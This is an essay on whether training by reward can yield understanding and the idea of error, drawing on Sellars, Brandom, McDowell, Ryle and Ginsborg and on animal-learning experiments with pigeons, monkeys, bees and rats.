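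The weak point is the step to self-criticism. A child could learn to say "I was wrong" whenever somebody frowned, which would give her a new response but not a standard. Sellars would answer that the words express a criticism only if they function as one, for instance by making her go back and look again. This is plausible, but he needs to say exactly what that function is, and Gauker (2025) objects that he never clearly explains the moves and transitions that are supposed to give expressions their meaning. The account also leaves open who trained the first trainers, but we can set that question aside when explaining how a child learns among people who already talk.

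### A parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, built his own theory on Sellars's. His best-known example separates a trained response from a judgement. Suppose somebody trains a parrot to say "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would report something red. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says the parrot and the person share a reliable disposition to respond. That alone isn't much, since iron also responds to its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others.

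The person also knows what follows from what she says. If the thing is red, then it is coloured and it isn't green, and if somebody tells her that it is scarlet, she has a reason to call it red. The parrot draws none of these conclusions. Brandom therefore denies that a trained response is sufficient for having a concept, and he takes drawing such conclusions as evidence of one. A patient trainer could get the parrot to add "coloured" after "red", so the best evidence, as with the udder, is a conclusion that nobody has rewarded.

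He also retells Sellars's story about how a speaker might come to talk about appearances. John sells ties and can reliably tell the green ones from the blue. When the shop gets electric light, he keeps calling blue ties green, as he and others discover when they take them outside. Under the lamps, he now says that he is disposed to call a tie green, and would do so if he didn't know that he was unreliable in such light. Eventually he shortens this to "It looks green".

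John still has the old disposition, but he declines to endorse what it inclines him to say. This clearly shows the difference between having a response and making a judgement, and it explains how someone could come to say Davidson's "That looks green". The story shows how someone who understands error learns to allow for a particular source of it, but not how John got the idea of being wrong. He already believes that ties don't change colour in a doorway, and he already treats what he sees in daylight as a reason to give up what he said inside.

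Brandom's account of sanctions goes further back, to creatures without language. Salis (2019) explains in *Implicit Norms* that Brandom wants to avoid both an endless series of rules for applying rules and reducing what people ought to do to what they regularly do. He proposes that a performance is correct or incorrect because members of a community treat it that way in practice, at the simplest level by rewarding and punishing each other.

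In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom imagines early humans who may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others might beat anyone who enters without one, which would be the same kind of training the dog received with the sofa. But the penalty might instead be losing the right to attend a festival. An offender who escapes a beating hasn't been punished, but one who sneaks into the festival and enjoys it like everyone else still has no right to be there. He has lost that right whether or not anybody manages to keep him out. The sofa rule also held without enforcement when the dog stayed with the easygoing friend, but the dog's expectations didn't reflect that.

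Anandi Hattiangadi objects that Brandom's account still reduces correctness to dispositions, because treating something as incorrect comes down to being disposed to sanction it. Salis replies that Brandom needs these dispositions for a practice to exist, but doesn't use them to explain what makes anything correct. On Brandom's view, assessments can themselves be correct or incorrect, and norms go "all the way down". This saves him from the objection, but it also means he has no explanation of how a creature that begins with beatings alone ends up recognising rights. He describes the creature before and after this change, and holds that we can't describe it afterwards without already using words like "ought" and "entitled".

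### An upbringing

John McDowell also thinks that we can't build norms out of causes, and he criticises Davidson for trying. Davidson held that what we sense causes our beliefs but can't justify them, since only a belief can be a reason for another belief. *Triangular Normativity?* (Lynch, 2017) reconstructs McDowell's criticism as follows: a belief has to be answerable to how things are, and it is hard to see how the world could count against a belief if all it does is cause one. Lynch points out that McDowell overlooks triangulation, which Davidson meant to bring in the norms through other people, but Lynch also argues that triangulation can't do so.

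McDowell thinks an adult's experience already involves concepts. When she sees that an animal has no udder, what she sees is itself a reason not to call it a cow. He writes in *Mind and World* (1994) that human beings are "born mere animals" and become thinkers as they grow up, mainly by learning a language. He calls what they acquire a second nature, since responding to reasons becomes as natural to them as flinching. His model is Aristotle's account of moral upbringing, in which good habits eventually enable a young person to see for herself why something is worth doing.

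This is an answer to the causal question, since it says that upbringing can turn an animal into a creature with concepts. But McDowell doesn't try to say how. Bakhurst quotes him saying that he feels misunderstood when people ask for a philosophical theory of second nature. He meant only to remind them of the obvious fact that adults have acquired their conceptual abilities. That reminder may be enough if the worry is that reasons have no place in nature. It helps little with the question about reward, because McDowell attributes the change to "education, habituation, or training", and the dispute is about whether those differ in what they can do.

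Bakhurst, whom Fisher and Tallant attacked for viewing teaching as imparting knowledge, wants to keep McDowell's picture but change its beginning. Sebastian Rödl had argued that training is the wrong way to describe what happens between parents and infants, and that without it the whole account of an animal becoming a thinker fails. Bakhurst agrees about training but thinks the account survives. In his view, philosophers have made the infant too passive. He draws on the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that children begin to share goals and attention with a partner at around their first birthday and become comfortable with a group's norms by about three. Bakhurst thinks negotiation, rather than training, characterises the earlier stage.

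If he is right, training doesn't have to come first, because a child who can't yet follow reasons can do more than undergo training. A baby who hands a ball back and forth with her father, for example, is neither following reasons nor being trained. The puzzle arose from the assumption that these were the only two options.

Bakhurst's other source, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, described how such exchanges might lead to a first meaningful gesture. A baby reaches for something too far away, and her hand stays in the air, grasping. Her mother takes this as pointing and fetches the thing. After a while the baby makes the movement towards her mother instead of the object, and it becomes a real pointing gesture. The movement had a meaning for the mother before it had one for the child. This is the courtesy Williams describes, but here the child goes on to use that meaning herself.

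Conditioning could explain this much, since reaching brought the toy. It doesn't as easily explain why babies point at things they can't have, such as a passing aeroplane, and are satisfied when somebody else looks up. If the other person's look is the reward, then the baby already cares whether someone else is attending to the same thing, which is part of what Davidson wanted to add to training.

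## Can a trained ability be understanding in its own right?

In most accounts of how a child gets from training to understanding, a trained response becomes understanding only once the learner can draw conclusions from it, criticise it or share it with somebody. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) thought that some trained abilities are understanding without any of this. In his view, someone who has learned to do a thing with care already understands it, and the performance does not need a separate judgement behind it to be intelligent.

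### Drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguishes two ways of giving people a second nature. Drill, which he equates with conditioning, repeats the same motions until the pupil can perform them automatically. Recruits learn to shoulder a rifle in this way, and children learn the alphabet. The result is a habit, in which each performance copies the last. Training includes plenty of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to make the pupil exercise his own judgement, and it produces an ability that can go on improving. A soldier needs training to read a map, and nobody expects him to do that in his sleep. (The ordinary word "training" is broader than Ryle's, since it also covers what happened to the dog on the sofa.)

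Most adults walk along a pavement by habit. Ryle contrasts them with a mountaineer who crosses ice-covered rocks in the dark, in a high wind. The mountaineer is ready for emergencies, saves his strength and tries things out. He tends not to repeat a mistake, and if a new trick works he keeps it and improves it. If a ledge feels slightly loose under his boot, he shifts his weight back before it gives way, tries a lower one, and is wary of the next ledge that looks like the first. He needn't say any of this to himself, because his care consists in how he walks.

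A single careful step may look like a habitual one. A boy who is thinking about cricket can give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem as a boy who works it out. So to find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck, Ryle looks at what else the soldier does. A marksman can get on or near the bull's-eye again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer. He can also tell his neighbour how much to allow for the wind. Ryle concludes that knowing how to shoot is a disposition that shows itself in indefinitely many ways, unlike a "single-track" disposition such as a reflex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that readers usually take him for a behaviourist, but he allowed that someone can also exercise an ability silently, in imagination.

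Davidson's premise is that a creature can have a trained disposition, however reliable, without any idea of being wrong. His examples are an octopus that picks the W and a mouse that says "cheese". Both dispositions are single-track, so they don't show that somebody could have all the mountaineer's skill and still lack the idea of a false step.

Ryle describes a case in which other people's reactions teach a standard. A boy could learn chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching other players and noticing which of his own moves they allow and which they reject. He knows how to play if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can't state the rules.

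But the boy presumably knew from other games what it is to break a rule, and Davidson agrees that correction can help a learner who already has the idea of error. Ryle's definition of training has the same problem, since criticism can't exercise a pupil's judgement unless the pupil already has some. Ryle also grants that learning anything beyond the simplest knacks takes some intellectual capacity, and says he could not have learned the breaststroke without understanding the lessons. So he makes a good case that someone can perform skilfully without making a separate judgement at the same time, but he doesn't show that training could produce such a skill in a creature with no judgement at all.

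One of Ryle's marks of intelligence is also too easy to satisfy. He says that in an intelligent practice, earlier performances modify later ones. But a rat learning to press a lever also meets this condition, because it does more of what brought food and less of what didn't. The mark distinguishes creatures that are still learning from those that have stopped, but it doesn't distinguish intelligence from conditioning.

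### Does the mountaineer know a truth?

Ryle was attacking intellectualism, the view that acting intelligently means being guided by truths one knows. He argued that if every intelligent act required considering a rule first, that considering would also have to be intelligent, and so would require earlier considering, without end. In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of intellectualism that avoids this regress. On their account, the mountaineer knows that a particular way of crossing the ice is a way for him to cross it, and he thinks of it in the practical manner of someone who can use it. He can act on this knowledge without considering it first, just as someone who knows that turning a handle opens a door simply turns the handle.

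If Stanley and Williamson are right, anyone who successfully trains a mountaineer has taught him a truth. But unlike Davidson, they don't require the mountaineer to understand that what he knows could have been false, so Davidson's premise about judgement would still need its own defence. If Ryle is right that the skill is not knowledge of a truth, the mountaineer may still have the idea of a false step. The dispute therefore doesn't settle what a trained learner grasps when she gets something right.

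### Forty, forty-two

Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher at Berkeley, has tried to say what understanding is for a learner who has not yet grasped any rule. *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity* (2012) adapts Wittgenstein's story of the builder and his assistant so that the builder also points to covered stones, and the assistant lifts the tarpaulin and says which kind each one is. If hypnosis or conditioning had produced all this behaviour, and the assistant felt compelled to do it, Ginsborg thinks it intuitively clear that he would not understand the word "slab". She doubts that adding another disposition, such as saying "Sorry, I meant block" after a second look, would help. This challenges Ryle, because it suggests that a person could correct himself as blindly as he made the first response.

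Ginsborg thinks the assistant lacks any sense that his response is the appropriate one. Her main example, in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), is a child who can recite the numbers into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos by copying other people. The child says "40" and then, without hesitating, "42". Somebody asks whether she should have said "43". She can't defend her answer by citing a rule. She might not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", and she may have no idea what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. But the suggestion surprises her, and she insists that 42 comes next. The child is claiming what Ginsborg calls primitive normativity. She takes 42 to be what she ought to say, given the numbers she has said so far, without deriving this from a rule.

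Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" from samples that were all green, opaque and inedible. The parrot will probably go on to say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. The samples didn't settle whether the word applies to such things, so the parrot's inborn way of generalising must have. Ginsborg accepts that the same two factors, training and a natural way of generalising from it, fully explain why the child says 42. The child's sense of fit doesn't make her say it. But unlike the parrot, she also takes her response to be the right one for the occasion.

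This places the child between having a bare disposition and grasping the rule "add two", and Ginsborg argues that learning requires a position like this. If the child had to grasp the rule before she could count by twos, she could not come to grasp it by counting by twos. If she had only a disposition like the parrot's, it is hard to see how strengthening it would bring her any closer to the rule. But if she sees the numbers as belonging together, she has at least begun to catch on to what they have in common.

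Ginsborg then uses the sense of fit to explain meaning. On her account, Jones means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and to regard each answer as fitting her earlier ones. If she is tired and says that 68 + 57 is 115, she has made a mistake, because 115 is not the answer she is disposed to regard as fitting. This is meant to answer Kripke's objection that dispositions determine only what Jones will say, not what she should say. Similarly, a child who reliably sorts green things into a box, and takes each one to belong there, already has the concept *green* in an undemanding sense. A trained ability would then be understanding in its own right if it came with the sense of fit.

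If a trained ability can be understanding in its own right, Davidson was wrong to think that having a concept requires knowing that one can be mistaken. Burge also denied this requirement. In Ginsborg's example, a child takes 42 to fit as the next number and 43 not to, but she needn't think another child who says 43 has made a mistake. For all she knows, the other child is saying numbers at random. Ginsborg can't let the sense of fit include the idea of error, because she wants to use that sense to explain how answers can be correct or incorrect. The child may therefore still lack the idea of error, which Davidson said correction could not teach. Verheggen, who defends Davidson on triangulation, asks how an awareness of fit becomes a grasp of the difference between correct and incorrect.

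*Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020) begins to answer this question. When someone points, we look from the wrist towards the fingertip, and Ginsborg thinks we also take this to be what the gesture calls for. Even a baby who claps whenever an adult claps may, in some sense, take clapping to be the thing to do. Following Wittgenstein, Ginsborg suggests that children understand "That's right" and "No!" through the accompanying tone and gestures. On this view, these are natural signs of what a child should or shouldn't do, and nobody has to learn to read them. Davidson had argued that a frown is just another event to a learner who lacks the idea of error. If Ginsborg is right, a child from the beginning takes a frown as a call to stop, so correction can guide the child in a way that mere punishment can't. But this claim about how infants experience frowns needs evidence about infants, because a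 baby who stops when her mother frowns may only have found frowns unpleasant.

### A feeling, or a concept in disguise?

Perhaps the child's sense of fit is only a feeling, such as pleasure in expecting an adult's approval. If so, she differs from the parrot only in having a more refined psychology. Ginsborg raises this possibility herself and admits she can't definitively rule it out.

A feeling of rightness can attach to almost anything familiar. Someone who grew up with a scratched record may feel that the song goes wrong when she hears it without the jump, though the jump was never part of the song. A child who found it natural to say 43 after 40 would be just as sure of her answer as a child who says 42. Ginsborg replies that the two children's convictions aren't on a par, because 42 fits and 43 doesn't, and that we need no neutral principle to back this up. Most people will agree with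 her about 42, but her reply concerns the numbers, and the objection was about what is going on in the child.

Ginsborg's reading of Kant offers a better reply. According to *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On*, when someone finds a cherry tree beautiful, part of her pleasure is the feeling that this pleasure is a right response to the tree. If that is possible, a state can be both a feeling and a claim, so calling the child's sense of fit a feeling is no objection. We would still need a way to distinguish that sense of fit from the comfort of familiarity.

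Thornton raises the opposite worry, that the child must already have a concept. In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* (2021), he asks whether she has any conception of what she is doing. If she has none, he thinks, she is no different from a creature whose behaviour happens to match a rule, and the numbers she gives fit indefinitely many rules. If she has a "local" conception, she can show by examples what belongs with what, though her grasp may fail for numbers above 100 or very pale shades of green. She then has a standard she could fail to meet. But a local conception is still a concept, so it can't explain how anybody acquires a first one. Thornton prefers the local conception anyway, because it can explain how a child gets from small concepts to larger ones.

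Ginsborg considers whether the child might be using the concept *same*, by following the rule "do the same as before". She replies that children learn the word "same" from examples too, and can do so only if they already sense which new uses fit the old ones. Besides, someone writing 1, 3, 5, 7 can wonder whether she is doing the same thing at each step without doubting that 9 comes next.

Adrian Haddock worries that the argument about "same" will also apply to "correct" and lead to a regress: if the child had to learn from examples what counts as correct, she would need an earlier sense of which uses of that word were correct. Ginsborg answers that recognising a step as correct doesn't depend on having learned the word. She had already conceded in 2011 that the child must have some concept of what is appropriate, but argued that this concept is a special case because nobody gets it by going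 on from examples. This stops the regress, but it also means that the child has the idea of correctness before she is taught, so reward can't teach it to her.

Alexander Miller doubts that we can make sense of fitting one's past use at all. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), he points out that people remember very little of their past use of "plus", and that no two people are likely to have used it in the same way, though all of them ought to answer 125. These points are weaker in the case of a child who has just heard herself count to 40. But suppose she had counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. Does 42 still fit? If we disregard the 15 because it was a mistake, Miller says, we are using the meaning of the instruction to decide which of her past numbers count. The child will very likely say 42 and feel that it fits, despite the 15.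 But then her feeling seems to be that 42 fits a pattern she has picked out from the numbers, and Ginsborg needs it to be that 42 fits the numbers themselves.

In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, Miller also finds no reason to prefer Ginsborg's view to McDowell's, which doesn't try to explain meaning in simpler terms. Ginsborg prefers her own because children do somehow get from counting to rules, and McDowell says little about how. That is a good reason to want an account like hers. But her account works only if the sense of fit is more than a comfortable feeling and less than a concept, and the arguments on both sides leave little room between the two.

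### Half a slab

If a trained ability differs from a drilled response, some behaviour should reveal the difference. But drill can produce imitations of the obvious signs, which are that a learner corrects herself, adapts to new cases and notices when her usual response doesn't fit.

Self-correction can be drilled, as with Ginsborg's assistant, who says "Sorry, I meant block" because a second look triggers the words. A correction is better evidence of understanding if it comes before anything bad has happened, as when the mountaineer takes his weight off the loose ledge. It also matters which corrections a learner accepts from others. Suppose a child is counting by twos, and her teacher frowns at 42 and smiles at 43. A child who only wants approval should switch to 43, while Ginsborg's child holds out for 42. She might do so from habit if she has heard the series often. The teacher could therefore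 try numbers she has never counted through by twos, frowning the same way at some right answers and some slips. A child who goes by approval will give way in both cases, and a stubborn child in neither. If the child keeps her right answers and gives up her slips, she is going by the series. Even so, she may not think of the slip as a mistake, since a reliable disposition to count by twos would also tend to produce the right number on the second attempt.

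The parrot that says "green" at an apple is already handling a new case. Ryle's marksman does something harder, because he has to aim further to one side as the wind rises to get the same result. But practice in enough different winds might have trained that adjustment too, so the best evidence of understanding comes from conditions unlike any in the learner's past. Ryle mentions a careful driver who has never imagined meeting a runaway donkey but is not unprepared for one.

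Suppose the assistant lifts the tarpaulin and finds half a slab, about the size of a block. If he has only been drilled, he will say "slab" or "block", whichever tendency is stronger, or hesitate if they are equally strong. Hesitation is easy to mistake for doubt, a problem psychologists also face when they test whether animals monitor their own uncertainty. If he turned the stone over to look for a broken edge, or called the builder across, that would be better evidence that he had noticed his usual response didn't fit, because he would be trying to find out which answer was right.

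A mountain goat on the mountaineer's rocks would show several of these marks. It places its feet carefully, adjusts to slopes it has never seen and draws back from a stone that shifts. The goat appears to understand something about rocks, and to this extent Ryle seems right that an ability can be a form of understanding. But the goat can draw back because it expects the stone to fall, without thinking that it was wrong to trust the stone. It may understand rocks very well without recognising a standard in the sense that mattered for the dog and the sofa.

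Ryle's chess player comes closer to that, because he protests at other people's forbidden moves. Suppose he captures a queen with a forbidden move and his opponent doesn't notice. If he takes the move back, he is doing more than avoiding moves that get rejected, since nobody rejected this one and it was winning him the game. Or suppose the players agree that, for one game, knights will move three squares and then one, instead of two and then one. Out of habit he moves a knight the old way, then puts it back before his opponent says anything. All his past success came with the old move, and nobody has yet rewarded the new one. He may expect an objection, but only because he understood the agreement.

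This test works only with a player who can understand an agreement. An experimenter can't tell a pigeon that the rule has changed, so she can only change which pecks produce grain. If the pigeon then changes its behaviour, it may just have learned which pecks now produce grain.

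## What have animals trained by reward been shown to learn?

Most experimenters who study concepts in animals reward an animal on some cases and then see what it does with others. For example, when a trainer changes the rule for a pigeon, the bird's new pecking is more informative if it carries over to cards the trainer hasn't yet used under that rule. In *Levels of stimulus control* (1990), the American psychologist Richard Herrnstein ranked the results of such experiments in five steps: simple discrimination, rote sorting, open-ended sorting, concepts, and the use of abstract relations.

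### People, trees and striped patches

Herrnstein and Donald Loveland had started this line of work in 1964 with "Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon". *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, describes the experiment. Hungry pigeons saw 80 colour slides of varied scenes, half of which included a person. Pecking earned grain only when the slide showed a person. After about 700 trials, the birds pecked more at the slides with people. When they were then shown 80 new slides, from the start they pecked more at the ones with people. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later trained pigeons to pick out trees, water and one particular person.

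Memorising the first 80 slides would not have helped with the second 80, so the pigeons had learned something more general, though it may not have been about people. In 1984 Sharon Greene found that pigeons trained this way relied mostly on unidentified features of the background. Pigeons came to rely on the person only when Edwards and Honig photographed each background twice, once with somebody in it and once without.

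Delius and colleagues also doubt that pigeons see a photograph as a picture of anything. Manufacturers design film and screens for human eyes, and pigeons see colour, depth and movement differently. In tests of whether pigeons can transfer a discrimination from real objects to pictures, or back, the birds manage only crude distinctions. Delius and colleagues say that, strictly, the 1976 experiments showed only that some pigeons had learned which pictures were worth pecking. Davidson said something similar about the octopus and its letters, but Delius and colleagues reached their conclusion by studying birds' eyes.

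Monkeys' vision is much more like ours than pigeons' is. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues trained three monkeys to sort pictures in more than ten ways, over roughly 315,000 trials. Wang uses a flamingo and a tuna to illustrate the same ambiguity as the pigeon's V and W. A learner that sorts the two correctly could be separating birds from fish or fliers from swimmers, and its response to a penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly, would help show which.

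The monkeys learned common categories in two or three days. They could then sort new pictures as animate or inanimate, indoor or outdoor, and physically large or small, including pictures of types of object they had not seen in training. When the experimenters assigned pictures to groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did badly on new pictures. They also failed to generalise a distinction between Eastern and Western objects, which people find easy. Their choices most resembled those of artificial neural networks trained on images alone, while people's choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. Wang leaves open whether the monkeys understood what it is to be alive or had learned to sort by visual patterns.

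There is good evidence that association and similarity are enough to explain how pigeons learn to sort pictures. Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, built a model with only two free parameters. It connects regions of a space of possible pictures to responses, and adjusts the connections by error correction, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. What the model learns about one picture carries over to similar ones. They compared the model with real pigeons that had sorted patches of stripes varying in fineness and tilt.

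In one task, pigeons sorted striped patches by the fineness of the stripes until each bird was right 85 per cent of the time. The experimenters then changed the rule so that the correct answer depended on the stripes' tilt. Some patches kept their old answer, some now had the opposite answer, and some came from a part of the range that the birds had not seen. The pigeons stayed accurate on the patches whose answer was unchanged, started around chance on the unfamiliar ones, and started well below chance on those whose answer had flipped. They improved only gradually, whereas a learner who worked out the new rule should have improved equally fast on all three kinds. Other pigeons showed the same pattern, at the same speed, on a version of the task that required using both fineness and tilt. The model reproduced all of these results.

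In another task, one category formed a ring around the other on a chart of fineness against tilt. After training, the pigeons classified new patches outside the outer ring and inside the inner ring more accurately than the patches they had trained with. The model did too, because those new patches were furthest from the training patches that required the other response. So even excellent performance on new cases doesn't show that an animal has grasped a rule.

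Turner and Wasserman acknowledge that they tried only one kind of associative model, and that pigeons might do something more sophisticated in other conditions. Striped patches are also much simpler than photographs of people. But the model sorts as well as the pigeons do, and nothing in it corresponds to the thought that a patch might belong in the other group, so accurate sorting alone doesn't show that pigeons have that thought.

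### Sets that only the rewards hold together

Herrnstein thought that if an animal has a true concept, what it learns about some members of a class should spread to the others more than their resemblance can explain. William Vaughan tested this in "Formation of Equivalence Sets in Pigeons" (1988), which Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues summarise in *A new approach to the formation of equivalence classes in pigeons*.

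Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets. Pigeons got grain for pecking at slides from one set and nothing for pecking at the others. Once they had learned this, he reversed the arrangement, and he went on to reverse it many more times. At first a pigeon would have had to relearn the slides one by one. Eventually, after seeing just a few slides under the reversed arrangement, it switched its response to all the rest. The pigeon couldn't have told the sets apart by their looks, since every slide showed trees, and it had not yet found out whether most of the slides now produced grain.

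A fairly simple mechanism could produce this striking result. Jitsumori and colleagues cite many experiments in which pigeons come to treat pictures that look nothing alike as interchangeable because each has been associated with the same third thing. In each of Vaughan's sets, pecking had been rewarded at the same times for all the slides. If those slides all came to evoke the same state in the bird, a few unrewarded pecks could change its response to that state, and so to every slide that evoked it.

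Jitsumori and colleagues tested whether pigeons would combine trained pairs into a larger class. They used two sets of four light patterns, with the patterns in each set labelled A, B, C and D. They trained four pigeons, by repeatedly reversing the rewards, to treat A and B alike, then C and D, then A and C, and B and D. They never trained A with D, or B with C. A pigeon that had formed a single class of four should reverse its choice for D when only the rewards for A had changed. Two pigeons passed for one of the two untrained pairs, and the other two passed for neither. A person told that A goes with C and C with D would readily infer that A goes with D.

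What happens with one slide affects what Vaughan's pigeons do with another, just as a missing udder should affect a learner who has just said "cow". The pigeon trained with one key for cattle and another for udders lacked this connection. But Vaughan's pigeon had been right about the first unrewarded slide until he changed which slides were rewarded, so the missing reward doesn't reveal a mistake in what the bird had learned. Switching quickly is a good way to keep up with such changes, and a bird could do it without ever thinking that it had been wrong.

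### The same as before

Sameness is a relation between things, not a visible feature like stripes. To test whether an animal can recognise it, experimenters show the animal a sample and then two other items, one of which matches. Delius and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Anthony Wright and others tested pigeons this way, using cartoon-like pictures of things such as bees, camels and accordions. One group trained on combinations of 152 pictures and took about 6,500 trials to reach 75 per cent correct. With pictures they had never seen, they got 80 per cent. Another group trained with only two pictures and reached 75 per cent in about 1,200 trials, but got only 55 per cent with new pictures, where guessing would give 50. Although both groups had earned grain by choosing the match, only the group with varied training learned to match pictures in general.

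Honeybees have learned to match from far less varied training. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes an experiment that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. A bee flew past a coloured disc at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and one with a different colour. The matching arm contained sugar solution. After 60 trials with blue and yellow, the experimenters replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal black-and-white stripes, which the bees had not seen in the maze. The bees still preferred the matching arm. Bees trained to match smells also preferred matching colours, and another group learned to choose whichever arm was different. On average, the bees chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time. They got no sugar during the tests with new materials, so they couldn't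 have learned the answers there.

Some critics argue that bees choose the option matching the sample because foraging bees stay loyal to one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that bees stay loyal to flowers that have fed them, and the sample at the entrance never held sugar. Loyalty is an even worse explanation for bees learning to choose the option that differs from the sample.

Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, offer a better rival explanation. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond up to 50 per cent less to something the bee has just encountered than they did the first time. Cope and colleagues simulated a small network with this property. The network learned to approach, or to avoid, whatever produced the stronger response to something new. It learned about as fast as real bees, and it transferred what it learned to new stimuli,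 since a colour and a smell can both be new. A bee with such a brain could succeed just by reacting differently to what it had recently encountered, without comparing two things and judging them the same.

The explanation is less natural for a later experiment that Giurfa also reviews. Bees matched displays by the number of items in them, and succeeded with two and three even when the colour, shape and arrangement of the items changed. The matching display didn't repeat the sample's appearance, so for the explanation to hold, something in the bee would have to register that the number was repeated. Giurfa concludes that bees use concepts, "irrespective of the nature of their conceptual knowledge". By this he means that they pass the tests psychologists use for concepts in other animals, which is true. Davidson would ask whether a bee in the wrong arm could think that it had misjudged the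 colour. The bees' choices give no sign of this, and the 25 per cent that are wrong look just like the right ones until the sugar fails to appear.

### What the lever brings

Rats can learn to perform an action and also learn what it leads to. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered any food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed it less than the others did.

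Rats pressed a lever less after the food it brought had been paired with illness, though no rat had ever pressed the lever and fallen ill. If training had only strengthened a habit of pressing, the illness should have made no difference to it. A dislike of the whole cage would not explain the drop, because rats with an aversion to the free food did not show it. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Further reward can remove this effect. Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed less after such an illness if they had earned food for 100 presses, but kept pressing if they had earned it for 500, so with enough practice pressing had become more like what Ryle called drill.

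Delamater reviews a variant of the experiment with the tone, the sugar and the illness, in which Peter Holland and colleagues paired tone and sugar 16 times for some rats and 112 times for others. After 16 pairings, the rats licked plain water during the tone as though it contained sugar. After 112, the tone had much less effect on how they licked, although both groups still went less often to the place where the sugar used to arrive. Delamater suggests that rats with little training mistake the water for sugar, while rats with more training can tell that it is water and still expect sugar to come. He calls this highly speculative. If he is right, a rat can expect sugar without mistaking water for it, which is a step towards distinguishing how things seem from how they are. But the tone may simply have come to activate a different brain system, in which case the rat need not have noticed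 its earlier mistake.

Rats are also bad at combining what they have learned. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, discusses work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. In another of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get at the food. A person would eventually notice the conflict between these two responses, but in the rats neither response seems to have affected the other.

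"Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'" (2013), by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, describes an experiment in which a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted extremely salty water into a rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that make a rat's body react as if it were dangerously short of salt. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, with no salt water, they went straight to it and gnawed at it.

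The rats had only had unpleasant experiences with that lever, so reward could not have taught them to approach it. They also had not tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it now tasted good. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published in 2009, describes earlier tests in which experimenters also kept rats from tasting salt in the new state until after the test. In some of these studies, rats that had once drunk a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt later sought out that liquid without the salt.

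The essay on the salt experiment attributes the change to both learning and inborn wiring. The rats had learned that the lever meant salt. An older part of the brain, including the hypothalamus, responds to the expectation of salt according to how much the body needs it. This response evolved because a lack of salt can kill. The rats' expectation stayed the same, but their response to it changed. This seems a good explanation. It also accounts for the sugar water if the inborn system responds only to outcomes expected within seconds, since the rat still had to walk from the lever to the drink. On this explanation, though, the rats did not correct a mistake, because the lever had meant a horrible taste on the earlier days and they were right to avoid it.

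### Declining the test

To be aware of its own mistakes, an animal would have to keep track of how well it was doing, apart from whether food arrived. Robert Hampton looked for this ability in "Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember" (2001). A monkey saw a picture on a screen, and the picture disappeared for a while. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could then take or decline a memory test, which was to pick out the original picture from four. On the rest, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

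Both of Hampton's monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. They made their choice before the four pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to a test that looked hard. Occasionally Hampton left out the picture they were supposed to remember, and the monkeys then declined the test much more often. They seem to have been responding to whether they remembered the picture.

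The psychologist Mike Le Pelley offered an associative explanation for such findings in "Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?" (2012). He simulated experiments in which monkeys sort displays into two classes and can decline the difficult ones. The simulated monkeys learned only how much reward each response to each display had brought. Near the boundary between the classes, both sorting responses often fail, so declining ends up with a higher value. The simulated monkeys therefore declined the same displays as the real ones, without any self-monitoring.

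Hampton's monkeys had no difficult display in front of them when they chose, so in an associative explanation the cue must be inside the monkey, most obviously the strength of its memory. Suppose a peanut is worth 1 to the monkey and a pellet 0.5. With a clear memory, it might pick the right picture 90 per cent of the time, so taking the test is worth 0.9. With no memory, it can only guess among four pictures, so the test is worth 0.25. Ordinary reward learning would then link "take the test" to a strong memory and "decline" to a weak one, just as it links pecking to one slide and not to another.

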